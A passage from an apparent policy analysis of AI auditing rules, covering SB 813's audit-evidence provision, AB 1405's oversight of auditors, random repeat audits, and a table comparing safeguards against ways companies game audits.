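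Auditors can be wrong, which is a good reason not to force companies to do whatever an auditor recommends. X used a version of this argument when it refused its first auditor's advice, saying the European Commission might disagree. A law can instead require the company either to make the change or to publish its reasons for refusing, and leave the final decision to a regulator. The Digital Services Act works roughly this way. Amodei wants to go further for frontier models and let the authorities block or reverse a release that fails safety standards, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. No US law lets the authorities do this on the basis of an audit.

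### Whether an audit should protect a company in court

An audit can also give a company a defence against people its system has harmed. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have given companies civil immunity for harm caused by an AI system that a private, state-designated body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Immunity would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for audits, but it would also have made lenient auditors far more valuable to them, since a certificate would protect a company even if the auditor had missed the fault.

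The final version of SB 813 grants no immunity. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to one of the standards identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a vendor's audit covered cybersecurity and a customer sues because the system gave dangerous medical advice. The vendor can show the court its audit, and the customer can reply that the auditor never tested medical advice, an argument the court might never have heard under a broad immunity.

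Companies can reply that an audit without legal protection mainly produces evidence for their opponents. O'Neil's prospective clients avoided audits for fear of this. The California rule gives a careful company some credit for commissioning an audit. But judges and juries will need to check closely what the audit covered, or a narrow one could persuade them that a company was careful about matters nobody examined.

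### Checks on the auditors

Rules for auditors achieve little if nobody checks the auditors' work. Under AB 1405, members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and audit firms can't punish employees who do so. The state agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, it must give them a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending designated auditors over failures such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor record-keeping.

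California's register therefore relies heavily on complaints, as New York's enforcement did. An applicant or customer is unlikely to know that an auditor skipped a test, especially if the report is private. Audit firms' employees are more likely to notice, so the protection for them may matter more than the public complaints page.

Licensed accountants can meet AB 1405's independence and reporting requirements by following their own profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the state's accountancy board. This spares them from following two sets of rules, but it also leaves much of the detail to the accounting profession. In Europe, the profession's industry guidance led auditors to give no opinion on some of the most important duties.

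Engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated part of the auditors' work, but neither Illinois nor California requires anyone to do this. If a regulator repeated one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor with five clients would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one audit checked each year. An auditor with one client would have only a 20% chance. But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could check part of every audit.

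The oversight board that Raji and colleagues proposed would supervise auditors. The Obernolte–Trahan draft contained a federal version, in which a government centre would license auditors, review their results and revoke the licences of those who broke the rules. Any such body would need its own experts, who are already in short supply. It would also need access to the same company secrets as the auditors, which would make companies more likely to resist. US regulators accepted these drawbacks when overseeing financial audits after Enron, with some success.

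### The safeguards compared

| Tactic | Safeguard | Where adopted | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hiring an unqualified or friendly auditor** | Registration, expertise and conflict rules | AB 1405 and SB 813, not yet in operation; Illinois from 2028; AEF-1, voluntary | Indirect: better-trained factory auditors recorded more violations |
| **Opinion shopping** | An outside body appoints and pays the auditor | Gujarat trial; not in the Illinois or California laws | Strong for pollution audits, as part of a package; untested for algorithms |
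| **Paying for a good result** | Ban on fees that depend on the result | Illinois; SB 813 | Weak: it leaves the hope of repeat business |
| **Narrowing the scope** | Minimum scope set by law | New York City; Digital Services Act; Illinois | Mixed: New York's audits met detailed rules and still told applicants little |
| **Withholding data** | Right of access | Illinois; Digital Services Act | Moderate: fuller access changed METR's view of Anthropic's monitoring |
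| **Hiding the report** | Required publication | New York City; Digital Services Act; Illinois | Mixed: it exposed many faults, but employers can avoid it by deciding the law doesn't apply |
| **Overwriting old reports** | Central archive and fixed formats | Proposed for New York City | Researchers documented the problem; nobody has tested the remedy |
| **Ignoring the findings** | Duty to fix or explain, backed by penalties | Digital Services Act; partly in Illinois | Moderate: in Gujarat, the plants most likely to face penalties made most of the cuts |
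| **Careless or dishonest auditing** | Repeat checks, inspections and removal | Removal in AB 1405; inspections in US financial auditing | Strong for repeat checks within the Gujarat package; weak for systems that rely on complaints |
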